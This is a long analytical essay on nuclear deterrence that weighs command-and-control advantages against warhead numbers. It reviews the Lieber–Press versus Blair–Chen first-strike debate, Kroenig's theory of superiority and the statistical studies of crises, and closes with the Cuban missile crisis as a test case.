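| The United States could prepare its bombers and submarines without Russia noticing | The first bombers need at least 12 hours and most of the force needs 72, and the activity is easy to detect |
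| Russia's 291 mobile ICBMs would all be in their garrisons, or satellites would see the nine or so outside | One or two regiments were usually in the field, sometimes three, and how often satellites could find them was an open question |
| The United States could sink any Russian missile submarine at sea | Tracking had probably become easier, but the evidence did not justify writing the submarines off |
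| American missiles would be at most 20 per cent less accurate in war than in tests | The starting estimate was already optimistic, so the total error might be 40 to 50 per cent |
| Russia could not launch on warning | This was reasonable, but the margin was at most a few minutes, and no careful planner would rely on it |

The mobile missiles matter a great deal because the attacker has to destroy all of them. A regiment has nine launchers. Suppose that the United States has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher in the field, independently of the others. With one regiment in the field, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of destroying all nine launchers. With two regiments the chance falls to 15 per cent, and with three it is below 6 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the dispute over whether one regiment or three would be in the field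 matters so much to the result. Lieber and Press's later work on accuracy and sensing examines whether satellites and other sensors have improved enough since then to change those odds.

Gaps in Russian warning also made the model's result possible. Since the Soviet collapse, Russia's early-warning satellites and radars had deteriorated so badly that they barely covered some routes American submarine missiles could take, especially from the Pacific. But a complete warning network might not have helped much. In 1992 the United States began deploying submarine missiles accurate and powerful enough to destroy silos, with flight times of 15 minutes or less. Blair and Chen estimated that these missiles would arrive slightly before Russian leaders could reach a decision, even if they were well informed. The missiles' speed and accuracy therefore contributed at least as much to the American advantage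 as better information did.

After correcting the assumptions, Blair and Chen estimated that between a handful and tens of Russia's mobile weapons would survive. They thought that many would be enough to rule out an unprovoked attack. An American president might reasonably consider a first strike only in a severe crisis, after becoming convinced that a Russian attack was imminent and unavoidable.

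Lieber and Press deliberately left an attack on the Russian command system out of their model. Blair and Chen thought such an attack was the only kind of first strike that could plausibly prevent retaliation. If it killed the leaders and cut the communication links in time, Russia could have no usable weapons, however many launchers survived.

But this weakness was old. Blair and Chen write that neither Washington nor Moscow had for a very long time had real confidence that it could absorb a massive attack and then retaliate, mainly because their command systems were vulnerable. Both had come to rely on launching early. Russia's submarine and mobile missile patrols had also collapsed as early as 1991. If such weaknesses gave an opponent political leverage, the United States should have had it throughout the next 15 years, but Blair and Chen found no sign of it. Russia and China neither rushed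 to rebuild their arsenals nor gave way in disputes, and the United States did not contemplate a preventive strike.

That is good evidence that a theoretical ability to disarm an opponent changes little in normal times. It is weaker evidence about a severe crisis, because Washington and Moscow never came close to one in those years. In a letter in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), Tom Sauer went further and argued that a single accurate, invulnerable weapon would be a sufficient deterrent. On that view, the only difference that matters is between no surviving weapons, as Lieber and Press estimated, and a handful, as Blair and Chen did.

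### An advantage that has to stay secret

The United States prepared to attack Soviet command in the later Cold War. Blair and Chen report that American war plans divided Soviet targets into four categories, including leadership, and required the forces to be able to destroy 70 to 90 per cent of each. In July 1980 Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that called for the ability to aim most of a first response at "military and control targets". The Office of Net Assessment respected the Soviet command system but had also found weaknesses in it that the United States could exploit. Civilian officials in the Reagan administration wanted to move even faster to make Soviet nuclear forces, command links and political leaders the main targets.

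New weapons made these plans more credible. Hermann judged that the Pershing II missiles the United States stationed in West Germany in the 1980s could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system. Hermann also judged that removing them under a 1987 treaty made crises more stable, especially from the Soviet point of view.

Soviet leaders were certainly worried about a decapitating first strike, and their fear did not depend on proof that the United States could carry one out. From 1981 to 1989, Soviet and East German intelligence jointly ran Project RYaN to detect signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the project in *Forecasting Nuclear War* as part of the Soviet response to a perceived threat of surprise decapitation by NATO.

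A state that proves it can paralyse an opponent's command also shows the opponent what to repair, so it may lose the advantage within months or years of revealing it. But if the state keeps its method secret, the opponent does not know to fear it, and the advantage is useless as a threat.

A government could announce that it intends to strike command targets without ever explaining how. The opponent then has to guess whether the threat is real, and may wrongly believe it or wrongly dismiss it. When outsiders used public data in the 2006 articles to claim that Russia could be disarmed, many Russians didn't believe it. Safranchuk (2006), a Russian nuclear analyst, reported that even conservatives such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov dismissed the idea of American primacy.

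Secrecy also leaves the attacker unsure of its own advantage. It can test a missile over the ocean, but it can't cut a rival's launch communications in peacetime to see whether they stay cut. It may not know about a backup link the rival has never used or a repair made last month. Leaders would have to risk their country on a capability never tested against its real target, and only a few people would have clearance to check the reasoning.

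Decapitation also conflicts with another part of the strategy. Since the 1970s, American planners had wanted options for a limited nuclear war that they could end early on acceptable terms. That requires someone on the other side who can agree to stop and whose forces will obey. A successful decapitation might remove the only people able to do that, and leave no one to restrain any crews that could still launch.

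### Why an attacker could not count on success

Governments responded to the fear of decapitation by making sure that destroying one set of targets would not disable their command systems. The simplest measure was to make command posts mobile. Edelman expects any serious decapitation attempt to destroy the fixed American alternatives to the Pentagon, because their locations are well known. From February 1961 until July 1990, the US Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times under the name Looking Glass. Its crew could take command of the bombers and missiles if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Other aircraft stood ready to take the president out of Washington.

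The US Navy built relay aircraft, known as TACAMO, to send orders to submarines, which are hard to reach. The current version can also relay orders to bombers and missile centres, and can launch the land-based missiles itself if their control centres are destroyed. Russia's General Staff in Moscow and several alternative command centres can fire distant missiles directly through a network with backup links. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a backup system for launching missiles after an attack on the leadership.

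Successors to the president need similar protection. In 1982 President Reagan approved a plan that put cabinet secretaries in teams with experienced officials who could support them if they had to take over. In a crisis several teams would leave for secret locations, so an attacker would have to find all of them.

Predelegation goes further, since it can allow retaliation even if the president is killed. By the end of 1956 President Eisenhower had authorised five senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in air defence, where a delay of minutes could let a bomber through. He then approved a second order that allowed commanders to retaliate if a Soviet attack had cut them off from the president. The detailed instructions were not finished until near the end of his term, partly because officials worried about escalation and the reaction of allies. Kennedy later denied having delegated the authority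 to anyone, but the orders remained in force, and President Johnson reaffirmed them in 1964. A Soviet attack on Washington in those years, intended to prevent the use of American weapons, might therefore have given commanders the authority to use them.

The small number of command targets can also understate how many warheads an attacker needs. Some are deep underground or well defended, and an attacker who wants to be nearly certain of destroying them has to use far more than one or two warheads on each. Blair and Chen give the example of a radar at Pushkino, north of Moscow, that controlled the city's missile defences. As late as 1991 the American war plan assigned 69 warheads to it.

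An attacker who disables the command system must also keep it disabled. Unlike a missile destroyed in its silo, a broken communication link may work again after a few hours, or a relay aircraft may take its place. Unless the attacker destroys the surviving weapons in the meantime, a single restored link can bring them all back into use. Missile submarines can stay at sea for weeks, so the attacker would have to keep them out of contact for just as long.

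Blair knew about these backups and still thought the American system too weak. In his 1985 book, he traces three decades of attempts to make the system survive, including alternative channels and special procedures, and finds that better Soviet weapons and the physical effects of large numbers of nuclear explosions kept creating new vulnerabilities. The backups can also share weak points. Looking Glass needed no warning because one of its aircraft was always flying. Today's airborne command post waits on the ground, ready to take off within minutes, so it depends on the warning system to detect an attack early enough for it to take off.

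Much of the disagreement comes from judging the same command system from the defender's position or the attacker's. Suppose that after a surprise attack, launch orders would have a 30 per cent chance of getting through. The defender could rightly call this a failure, since it would probably never retaliate. But the attacker would face a 30 per cent chance of being hit with every weapon that survived, which would be enough to deter most governments. Blair's evidence that a state could not rely on its command system is therefore compatible with the view that an attacker could not rely on destroying it.

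Analysts disagree about how great the present danger is. Edelman cites James Acton's 2025 study of command survivability as a much more optimistic assessment, which judges the threat to the American system manageable. In *Loose cannons*, 35 years after his book, Blair (2020) still called for a robust and enduring command system, so that the United States could give up first use and launch on warning and rely on retaliation alone. Edelman wants the new airborne command posts to arrive on schedule, and he wants senior officials to practise their evacuation and succession plans regularly and tell the public they have done so. These steps would give Russian and Chinese planners more reason to doubt that a decapitating strike could work.

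## The view that warhead numbers still count

Even a perfect command system cannot replace the warheads that an attack destroys. People who think warhead numbers matter most base their argument on this limit and point out that attackers face a similar one. Good sensors can show an attacker where a target is, but the attacker still has to use at least one warhead on it, and often two, because missiles sometimes fail or miss.

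### Silos that absorb an attack

Suppose a state builds 300 silos, roughly as many as China has added since 2020, and puts a single-warhead missile in each. An attacker that aims two warheads at every silo needs 600, about a third of what the United States now deploys. The silos are visible in satellite photographs, so better methods of locating them would not reduce the number of warheads needed. If each warhead has the 80 per cent success rate used earlier for the draw-down curve, the 600 warheads destroy about 288 missiles and leave about 12.

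Sensors could reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs only by revealing more than the silos' positions. China has probably filled only about a third of its 300 new silos, and an attacker that knew which ones would need some 200 warheads instead of 600. It could instead fire one warhead at each of the 300 silos, see which 60 or so survived, and fire again at those, using about 360 in total. But the crews in the surviving silos might launch before the second salvo arrived.

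The United States also relies on numbers to protect its silo-based missiles. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, write that any single American ICBM is vulnerable to Russian missiles, but that there are enough of them for many to survive even a major strike.

Warhead numbers also limit what the United States could strike. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America’s ICBMs*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts American deployed warheads at about 1,419, lower than the FAS figure. It counts about 460 Chinese ICBMs and 560 Russian ones, including some that Russia has not deployed. Assigning one warhead to each missile would leave about 400 for all other targets, including air bases, ports and command posts. Assigning two to each would take 2,040, over 600 more than the United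 States has deployed by this count.

American planners had a similar problem in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building silos quickly. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, later explained that there were more targets than Minuteman missiles. The planners' solution, known as MIRV, was to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. In 1967 Paul Nitze compared two missiles for Congress, one with a single ten-megaton warhead and the other with ten 50-kiloton warheads. The second had a twentieth of the explosive power but could destroy 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos and ten times as many airfields.

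CSIS recommends putting extra warheads on the Minuteman missiles again. Lieber and Press estimate that those missiles could carry another 400 warheads, and the submarines at sea another 500 to 1,000.

Extra warheads on the same missiles make a force more destructive but not harder to destroy. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, measures the attacker's gain by dividing the number of warheads on a target by the number needed to destroy it. If each silo holds one warhead and takes two to destroy, the attacker destroys half a warhead for each one it uses. With three warheads in each silo it destroys one and a half, and with ten it destroys five. An attacker therefore needs no more warheads to destroy 900 warheads in 300 silos than to destroy 300 in the same number of silos, and it has a better reason to strike first. The American government used this argument in 2010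 to support reducing its ICBMs to one warhead each. CSIS acknowledges the danger but thinks falling behind in counterforce would be worse.

### Two opponents at once

For decades American planners sized their nuclear forces against Moscow and assumed that whatever remained after a war with it would be enough to deter China. Weaver and Woolf (2024), in *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment*, argue that this approach will no longer work if China's arsenal approaches the size of the deployed American force.

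Greg Weaver, who wrote the part on military requirements, worries that one opponent might attack while the United States is already fighting the other, or that both might attack together. The United States would struggle to supply two large conventional wars at once. If it and its allies do not build enough conventional forces for both, it will have to depend more on nuclear weapons in one of them, a role its planned force was not designed for. Weaver assumes that, even with a larger arsenal, no major power could win a large nuclear war against another without suffering damage that threatened its existence.

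Lieber and Press describe a related problem, the "third man in". If Russia strikes American nuclear forces, the United States can retaliate with the weapons that survive, but every warhead it fires at Russia is one fewer to deter China. A president might therefore hold back, and Russia, expecting this, might be bolder from the start. The same problem could arise with the roles of Russia and China reversed. More accurate weapons and better sensors make it worse, since fewer American weapons would survive the first attack and the third state would be better able to destroy the rest.

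How large a reserve the United States needs depends mostly on what it wants to hit. The National Interest's *The Danger of an Inadequate Nuclear Threat Assessment* describes an attack that destroys the American ICBMs, the bombers and every submarine in port, leaving about 480 warheads on six submarines at sea. The article cites an estimate that Russia and China might together have over 700 silos, which would take about 1,400 warheads to attack at two per silo. The surviving 480 could cover only 240 silos, with none left over, though many silos might be empty by then. If the United States instead threatened each country's cities with 100 warheads, it would have 280 left.

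Current American policy forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so planners have to cover hundreds of military targets, many of them hardened, with whatever weapons survive an attack. Lieber and Press would keep counterforce options for smaller conflicts but threaten cities in response to a massive attack on the American homeland. They suggest that, for the threat against cities alone, a total of 1,000 weapons might guarantee that 100 survive. They answer the moral objection by arguing that current plans would also kill millions, because many military targets are inside cities. Their strategy would avoid a build-up, but only if the United States openly threatened deliberate attacks on civilians, which its policy now forbids.

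Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* (2026), call for a much larger American arsenal, roughly equal to those of Russia, China and North Korea combined. They accept that this might cause an arms race but think inferiority would be worse. Weaver also wants a larger and more varied force, but says the United States could probably deter both Russia and China without matching their combined deployed strategic warheads.

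Weaver has the better argument, because deterrence depends on what survives an attack and what it can destroy, and neither requires having as many warheads as everyone else. Matching rivals' combined warhead total also cannot work as a general rule. If the United States had as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia had as many as the United States and China together, China would have to have none.

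The possibility of a joint Russian and Chinese first strike might also be a weaker reason to build more weapons than it seems. Lieber and Press consider such a strike extremely unlikely. Weaver adds that the extra warheads in a joint strike would make little difference at present, because Russia or a fully armed China could alone attack everything it can locate.

That would change if new sensors could narrow a submarine's position to a small area without pinpointing it. An attacker could then try to cover the whole area with warheads, and a larger arsenal would let it cover more areas. Halving the radius of each area would cut the warheads needed by about three-quarters. Better sensing and a larger arsenal would then reinforce each other, and an attacker with only one of them might achieve nothing.

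### A projected three-to-one disadvantage

Peter Huessy, an American defence analyst, gives the most alarming version of the numbers argument in *Do Nuclear Numbers Matter* (RealClearWire, 2026). He projects that Russia and China together could deploy over 11,000 long-range warheads by the mid-2030s, which would leave the United States with "at least a 3-to-1 numerical disadvantage".

He takes the US Defense Intelligence Agency's missile forecasts and multiplies them by the number of warheads each missile might carry. For Russia, he assumes 50 heavy Sarmat missiles with 20 warheads each, 350 Yars missiles with four each, 1,152 warheads on submarines and about 1,000 on bombers, for a total of 4,552. For China, he assumes 700 ICBMs with between three and ten warheads each, plus 576 warheads on submarines. Fully loaded American forces would carry 3,456 warheads.

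These assumptions give Russia and China a combined total of about 7,200 to 12,100. At the low end the disadvantage is only about two to one, so his figures do not support "at least" three to one. Other ways of counting give much smaller gaps.

| What is counted | Russia and China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads now (FAS) | about 1,830 | 1,770 | 1.03 to 1 |
| Military stockpiles now (FAS) | 5,020 | 3,700 | 1.4 to 1 |
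| Russia's present strategic warheads all loaded, plus 1,500 for China | about 4,100 | 3,456 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Huessy's assumptions, low end | about 7,200 | 3,456 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Huessy's assumptions, high end | about 12,100 | 3,456 | 3.5 to 1 |

The main problem with Huessy's count is that it includes every warhead Russian and Chinese missiles could carry, whether or not those warheads exist. FAS estimates that Russia has about 2,600 strategic warheads, deployed and in reserve, so it would have to build or convert nearly 2,000 more to match his count. His American total also assumes maximum loading, but it is below the existing American stockpile, though Huessy says it might exceed the number of warheads available.

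The high Chinese figure is even less plausible. It requires ten warheads on every ICBM, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, the missiles in the new silos are DF-31s. Huessy says a version of that missile has three warheads.

China would also need far more nuclear material to reach Huessy's high figure of nearly 7,600 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that it has about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough, with its enriched uranium, for perhaps 1,000 warheads. By some estimates, two new reactors could add over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year if they work as planned and China uses them for weapons. That would be enough for about 110 warheads a year, at the roughly three kilograms per warhead implied by these figures. At that rate, China would need around 60 years to get from 1,000 warheads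 to Huessy's figure. It could build more reactors, but it could hardly build enough to reach that number by 2035.

Huessy is right that Russia and China together could outnumber the United States, and that the Americans would need time to respond. He reports that loading the extra warheads would take at least four years. He also asks why governments have insisted on verifiable limits in arms treaties if numbers don't matter. One answer is that limits make an opponent's forces more predictable, which helps even a government that sees no benefit in more warheads.

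### Why the side with less to lose might win a crisis

Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, argues that a nuclear advantage can help a state even if nobody fires a weapon. He set out the theory and tested it statistically in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), then expanded it in a book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018).

A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy its own country, but it can raise the risk of one, for example by putting forces on alert or fighting a limited battle. The crisis continues until one side finds the risk too high and backs down. Kroenig argues that the side expecting less damage from a nuclear war can tolerate more risk, so it is more likely to get its way.

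A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *V* be what a state loses by backing down and *D* the damage it expects from a nuclear war. It should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below *V*/*D*. If each side would lose 10 units by backing down, and war would do 100 units of damage to the first and 200 to the second, the first would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent and the second only 5 per cent. But if the second side had three times as much at stake, it would accept up to 15 per cent and could outlast the first.

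Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal reduces the damage a state can expect in a nuclear war in two main ways. The state can destroy more of the opponent's weapons before launch, and the opponent has more military targets to attack before turning to cities. But silos draw warheads away from cities only if the opponent chooses to attack them, and an opponent that mainly wants to punish can aim at cities from the start.

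Charles Glaser, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, challenged the book in Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*. He agrees that the difference between one warhead and ten is huge, so an advantage over North Korea could matter in a crisis. But after tens of explosions on major cities and transport hubs, and certainly after hundreds, he expects the economy and society to collapse, so further warheads would add little. In the calculation above, the two sides might then expect damage of 200 and 205 and so accept risks of 5 per cent and 4.9 per cent, a difference no leader could detect.

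Kroenig replied that Glaser had not justified any particular cut-off. Millions of people would survive even a very large attack, he argued, and a government has a duty to save as many as it can. He also pointed out that American officials still wanted to limit damage in 1979, when the Soviet Union had over 20,000 nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that officials cared about differences in damage, but it does not show that they would have taken more risks because of them. Glaser seems more convincing about large arsenals, since the uncertainty in any estimate of the damage would probably be greater than the difference between the two sides.

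Negeen Pegahi, another reviewer, questioned how Kroenig measures superiority. Suppose a country of one billion people expects 34 million casualties and a country of 100 million expects 33 million. By absolute numbers, the smaller country has the advantage, although it would lose a third of its population and the larger one only about 3 per cent.

Kroenig answered a related criticism by explaining that his theory is about vulnerability to nuclear war, and that warhead counts are only a convenient proxy for it in statistical work. The theory is therefore a much weaker argument for larger arsenals. In the earlier example, a well-hidden force of 300 warheads with reliable communications could be expected to retaliate with more weapons than a force of 1,500, so the smaller force could be superior in terms of expected damage. A state that used better sensors to disarm its opponent would gain the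 same kind of advantage as one that built more warheads. Numbers may still have a special influence in a crisis, because an opponent can see them more easily than good command.

### What extra warheads can insure against

A larger arsenal is easier to justify as insurance than as a means of winning disputes. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that a state needs only a force that can survive any attack and do unacceptable damage in return, and that anything more suggests an intention to strike first and encourages opponents to respond. But a government cannot know exactly how many of its weapons would survive and work, so it may reasonably want more than the minimum. Extra warheads can make up for missiles that prove less reliable than expected, an opponent's new missile defences, or the loss of one part of the force.

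A larger arsenal can make up for a partial failure of command. Suppose a government thinks it must be able to fire 100 warheads to deter an attack. If 150 survive a first strike, its orders have to reach two-thirds of them, but if 600 survive, they have to reach only one-sixth. The larger force could therefore tolerate much worse communications, as long as the failures did not affect every unit at once.

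This insurance works best when the extra warheads are on separate launchers with separate ways of receiving orders. The six submarines in the *National Interest* example carry 80 warheads each. If four lost contact, the other two could still fire 160. But if all six depended on the same transmitter, losing it could cut off all six. Warheads in storage are poor insurance against a surprise attack, because loading them takes far longer than the attack would last.

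## The view that neither advantage can be used

Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, two American political scientists, thought that being ahead in command or warheads no longer helped, whereas people who put either one first think it does. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an opponent's army before it could do great harm to the opponent's population, so a stronger army protected the people at home. A nuclear power can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. Scholars call this change the nuclear revolution. Jervis's article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, published in the winter of 1979–80, states the main consequence in its title.

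On this view, neither more warheads nor better command can make the chance of retaliation low enough to justify an attack. Suppose that losing a few cities would be 100 times as bad for a government as disarming its rival would be good. An attack then makes sense only if the chance of any retaliation is below 1 per cent. A government whose sensors and jamming cut that chance from 95 per cent to 30 per cent would have a huge command advantage, but it would still have no reason to attack. The factor of 100 is invented, but even with a factor of ten, the chance of retaliation would have to be below 10 per cent.

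The argument holds only while retaliation stays likely, so command still matters. Preble and Ruiz, who defend the argument in their paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, write that a force that survives a first strike is not a credible deterrent if an opponent can disable it by cyberattack or keep it from launching. They want a state to protect the whole chain from the leader to the target.

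They also separate deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something, such as withdraw its troops. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1959 that deterrence "does not depend on superiority", because a threat to answer an attack on one's own country is easy to believe. Compellence is harder because the state making the demand has to threaten nuclear war over something less than its survival. If a nuclear lead has any use short of war, it should show up in compellence, and political scientists have looked for it in the record of past crises.

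### Counting wins and losses

Kroenig, who argues that the side with less to lose can run more risk, tested his theory on crises between nuclear powers. In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann studied coercive threats in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and reached the opposite conclusion. In *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), Sukin presented a new analysis of crises that she did with Abby Fanlo.

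| | Cases | Nuclear advantage | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | 20 crises, giving 52 observations | More warheads than the opponent | The state achieved its goals | 54% for the superior side, 15% for the inferior side |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats, 1918–2001 | A nuclear arsenal | The target gave in before the challenger used force | Nuclear states did no better than others |
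| Sukin | Crises between nuclear states up to 2010 | At least a set multiple of the opponent's warheads, for every possible multiple | The state achieved its goals | No advantage once one side had twice as many |

Kroenig's 52 observations cover only 26 pairs of opponents, because each pair appears twice, once from each side. His percentages amount to 14 wins for the superior side and four for the inferior one. If three of the superior side's wins had gone the other way, the score would be 11 to seven. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and corrected the margins of error for this double counting. Higgins also showed that superior and inferior states differed in so many other respects that the answer depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. Across many models, though, states with an assured second strike won more often.

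The way researchers count crises also matters. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, on the blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates in Kroenig's 20 crises. Their result probably differs from his because he counts pairs of opposing states. A crisis with several allies on one side yields several pairs, so a few large confrontations weigh more heavily in his figures than in theirs.

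Their own study covers a broader kind of event. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a case enters the data when a state demands a change in the status quo and backs the demand with a threat of force, made verbally or through an action such as a troop deployment. It counts as a full success only if the target complies without the challenger having to use force. Nuclear states had only ten full successes. Preble and Ruiz cite the two scholars' later book, in which states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons.

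Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that a threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or punish a refusal without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. Their evidence is strong against the idea that a nuclear arsenal generally makes demands succeed. It applies less directly to contests between two nuclear powers, because many of the targets had no nuclear weapons.

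Sukin and Fanlo tested the effect of numbers more directly. They found a benefit, as Kroenig had, when they counted a single extra warhead as superiority, but it disappeared when they kept only crises in which one side had at least twice as many warheads. The benefit therefore came from nearly equal pairs, in which a lead of 10 or 20 per cent can hardly have decided the outcome. In crises where one side had at least 18 times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred the stronger 82 per cent of the time, and states with a lead of 50 to one or more always failed.

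Sukin thinks weaker states show more resolve because their survival often depends on it. If so, the ratio partly reflects how much each side had at stake, and extra warheads may not themselves cause failure. She gave the ratio between the American and Chinese arsenals in 2023 as 18 to one. It is about six to one in the FAS stockpile estimates for 2026, so the finding about very lopsided crises may no longer apply to the United States and China.

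### Why the studies disagree

Governments choose which crises to enter. A state that expects to lose may give way before anyone issues a threat, and the data then omit its concession. The data therefore include only crises in which both sides thought they had a chance of winning.

A stronger state may also demand more. For example, a country might be able to get a border village by threatening its neighbour. If it acquires nuclear weapons and then demands a whole province, the neighbour may be as likely to refuse as before, so the country's success rate stays the same even though it gains far more when it succeeds. This problem came up when Kroenig objected that the threat data must be flawed, since they showed no benefit from stronger conventional forces either. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that bargaining theory predicts exactly this lack of benefit. A further post on Duck of Minerva agreed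 with them about the theory but added that the same reasoning weakens their finding about nuclear weapons.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think selection effects have misled both camps. If states have had the chance to stay out of a crisis, those still in it will be well matched in commitment and capability, so nobody can predict the winner from the balance of forces beforehand. The outcome then depends on how the two sides signal during the crisis. A surprise threat is different because its target had no chance to back out.

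Scholars also disagree about who won. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River and killed 31 of them. The Soviet Union responded with military pressure and a campaign of nuclear threats, and a KGB officer asked an American official what Washington would do if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear installations. China, which had resisted negotiations, agreed to talk. Kroenig counts the crisis as a rare success for nuclear coercion. Preble and Ruiz object that China conceded nothing of substance and that the talks settled nothing for more than two decades. Both descriptions fit the events, and the choice between them matters in a dataset this small. Sukin and Fanlo coded the outcomes in six ways, including one that followed Kroenig on this crisis, and a large lead did not help in any of them.

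Some of the cases may not be comparable. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue that different nuclear crises follow different logics, which would help explain why results change with the choice of cases. According to Preble and Ruiz, neither side in the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan reliably knew which of them was ahead. A lead that neither side could reliably identify is very unlikely to have decided the outcome.

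*Threading the Needle* (2025) leaves nuclear superiority a limited role. A large lead can help a state that is weak in conventional forces when it responds to a threat by threatening to escalate as a last resort. That seems to be about as large a role as the statistics allow. They make a large, general benefit from extra warheads unlikely, but a sample of about twenty crises is too small to rule out a benefit in particular circumstances.

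### Command is missing from the data

All three studies measure arsenals, but not how well a government could detect an attack or get its orders through. Their closest measure is second-strike capability, which Sukin and Fanlo credit to any state with submarine-launched missiles, mobile missiles or nuclear-armed aircraft constantly in the air. Having such forces means that some weapons would probably survive an attack, but not that anyone could order their use. By this standard, the United States had second-strike capability in 1961, even though McNamara reported weaknesses in its command system to Kennedy that year.

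The statistics therefore test only the claim that a larger arsenal gives no usable advantage. To test the same claim about better command and control, a researcher would have to estimate, for each crisis, how quickly and reliably each side could have ordered a launch and what its opponent believed about this. Most of that information is secret or was never recorded. The case against a usable command advantage rests instead on the logic of retaliation and a few episodes, such as the 15 years in which the United States gained no visible leverage from Russia's broken warning system.

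### What the American lead bought in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a good test because the United States was ahead in almost everything. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) counts about 27,000 American nuclear weapons and 3,000 Soviet ones, of which the United States could have fired about 3,000 in a first salvo and the Soviet Union 250. American nuclear forces were also much readier, and the United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba.

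The crisis began when American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On 16 October, in a meeting he secretly recorded, Kennedy discussed with his advisers whether the United States could destroy the missiles before anyone fired them. "What difference does it make?" he asked. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." Bernstein reports that Kennedy, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military danger. After the crisis Kennedy told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone, which he thought numbered about two dozen, "would have been a substantial deterrent to me".

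These remarks fit the nuclear revolution closely. A president with a ten-to-one lead thought that two dozen missiles might be enough to stop him. But Kennedy took a serious risk of war to remove weapons he considered militarily unimportant. That same day, he explained that he had publicly said he would not allow them and that doing nothing now would increase the risks. The missiles mattered to him politically, and Waltz and Jervis's argument does not rule out numbers mattering in this way.

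The settlement also looks less like a victory for the stronger side than it did at the time. On 27 October Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The United States also publicly promised not to invade Cuba. The administration hid the promise about Turkey, and Bundy later admitted that "we misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies". For about 25 years, most people who judged the crisis an American triumph did not know about that promise.

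Twenty years after the crisis, six of Kennedy's officials denied in *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Rusk, McNamara and colleagues, 1982) that the nuclear lead had been critical. They wrote that none of them had "ever reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort", and credited the superior ships, aircraft and troops near Cuba, which made a blockade possible and an invasion believable. Kroenig discounts this statement because its signatories were then criticising President Reagan's arms build-up. The six also signed a single text rather than giving independent recollections, and Dean Rusk, who had been secretary of state, recalled in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum ca. 1985* that Bundy took the lead in drafting it.

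Not everyone in the room agreed with them. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said later that American nuclear preponderance "made the Russians back off". According to Preble and Ruiz, Dillon had not known about the missile trade, so he was explaining a more complete Soviet retreat than took place. Kennedy's recorded words are better evidence than any of these recollections because he spoke them before he knew how the crisis would end.

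Still, they show only how Washington saw the lead. It could have frightened Khrushchev without reassuring Kennedy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), concluded that the strategic balance did matter in 1962 and that nuclear forces can carry political weight, though he drew few policy lessons. The United States also had both nuclear and conventional superiority, and according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2018), it is still hard to tell which was more decisive.

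The lead may have helped to cause the crisis. Bernstein lists narrowing the gap in long-range missiles among the Soviet motives that historians now consider important. Khrushchev had good reason to worry about the gap. The United States had about 177 ICBMs. American officials thought the Soviet Union had about 75, but it probably had between 20 and 44, so the American lead was larger than they believed. If they had known this and attacked, a strike that destroyed nine in ten of the Soviet ICBMs would still have left between two and four, along with any surviving bombers and submarines.

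Command mattered in 1962, mainly because both governments came close to losing control. During the crisis an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters with nuclear weapons took off to help it. On 27 October American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Preble and Ruiz write that its captain thought war had begun and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused to consent. Kennedy's six officials thought the gravest danger was that one or both leaders would lose control of the conflict. A government is safer from that danger when its opponent's command system works well, so an advantage over that system doesn't help.

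### Why governments keep competing

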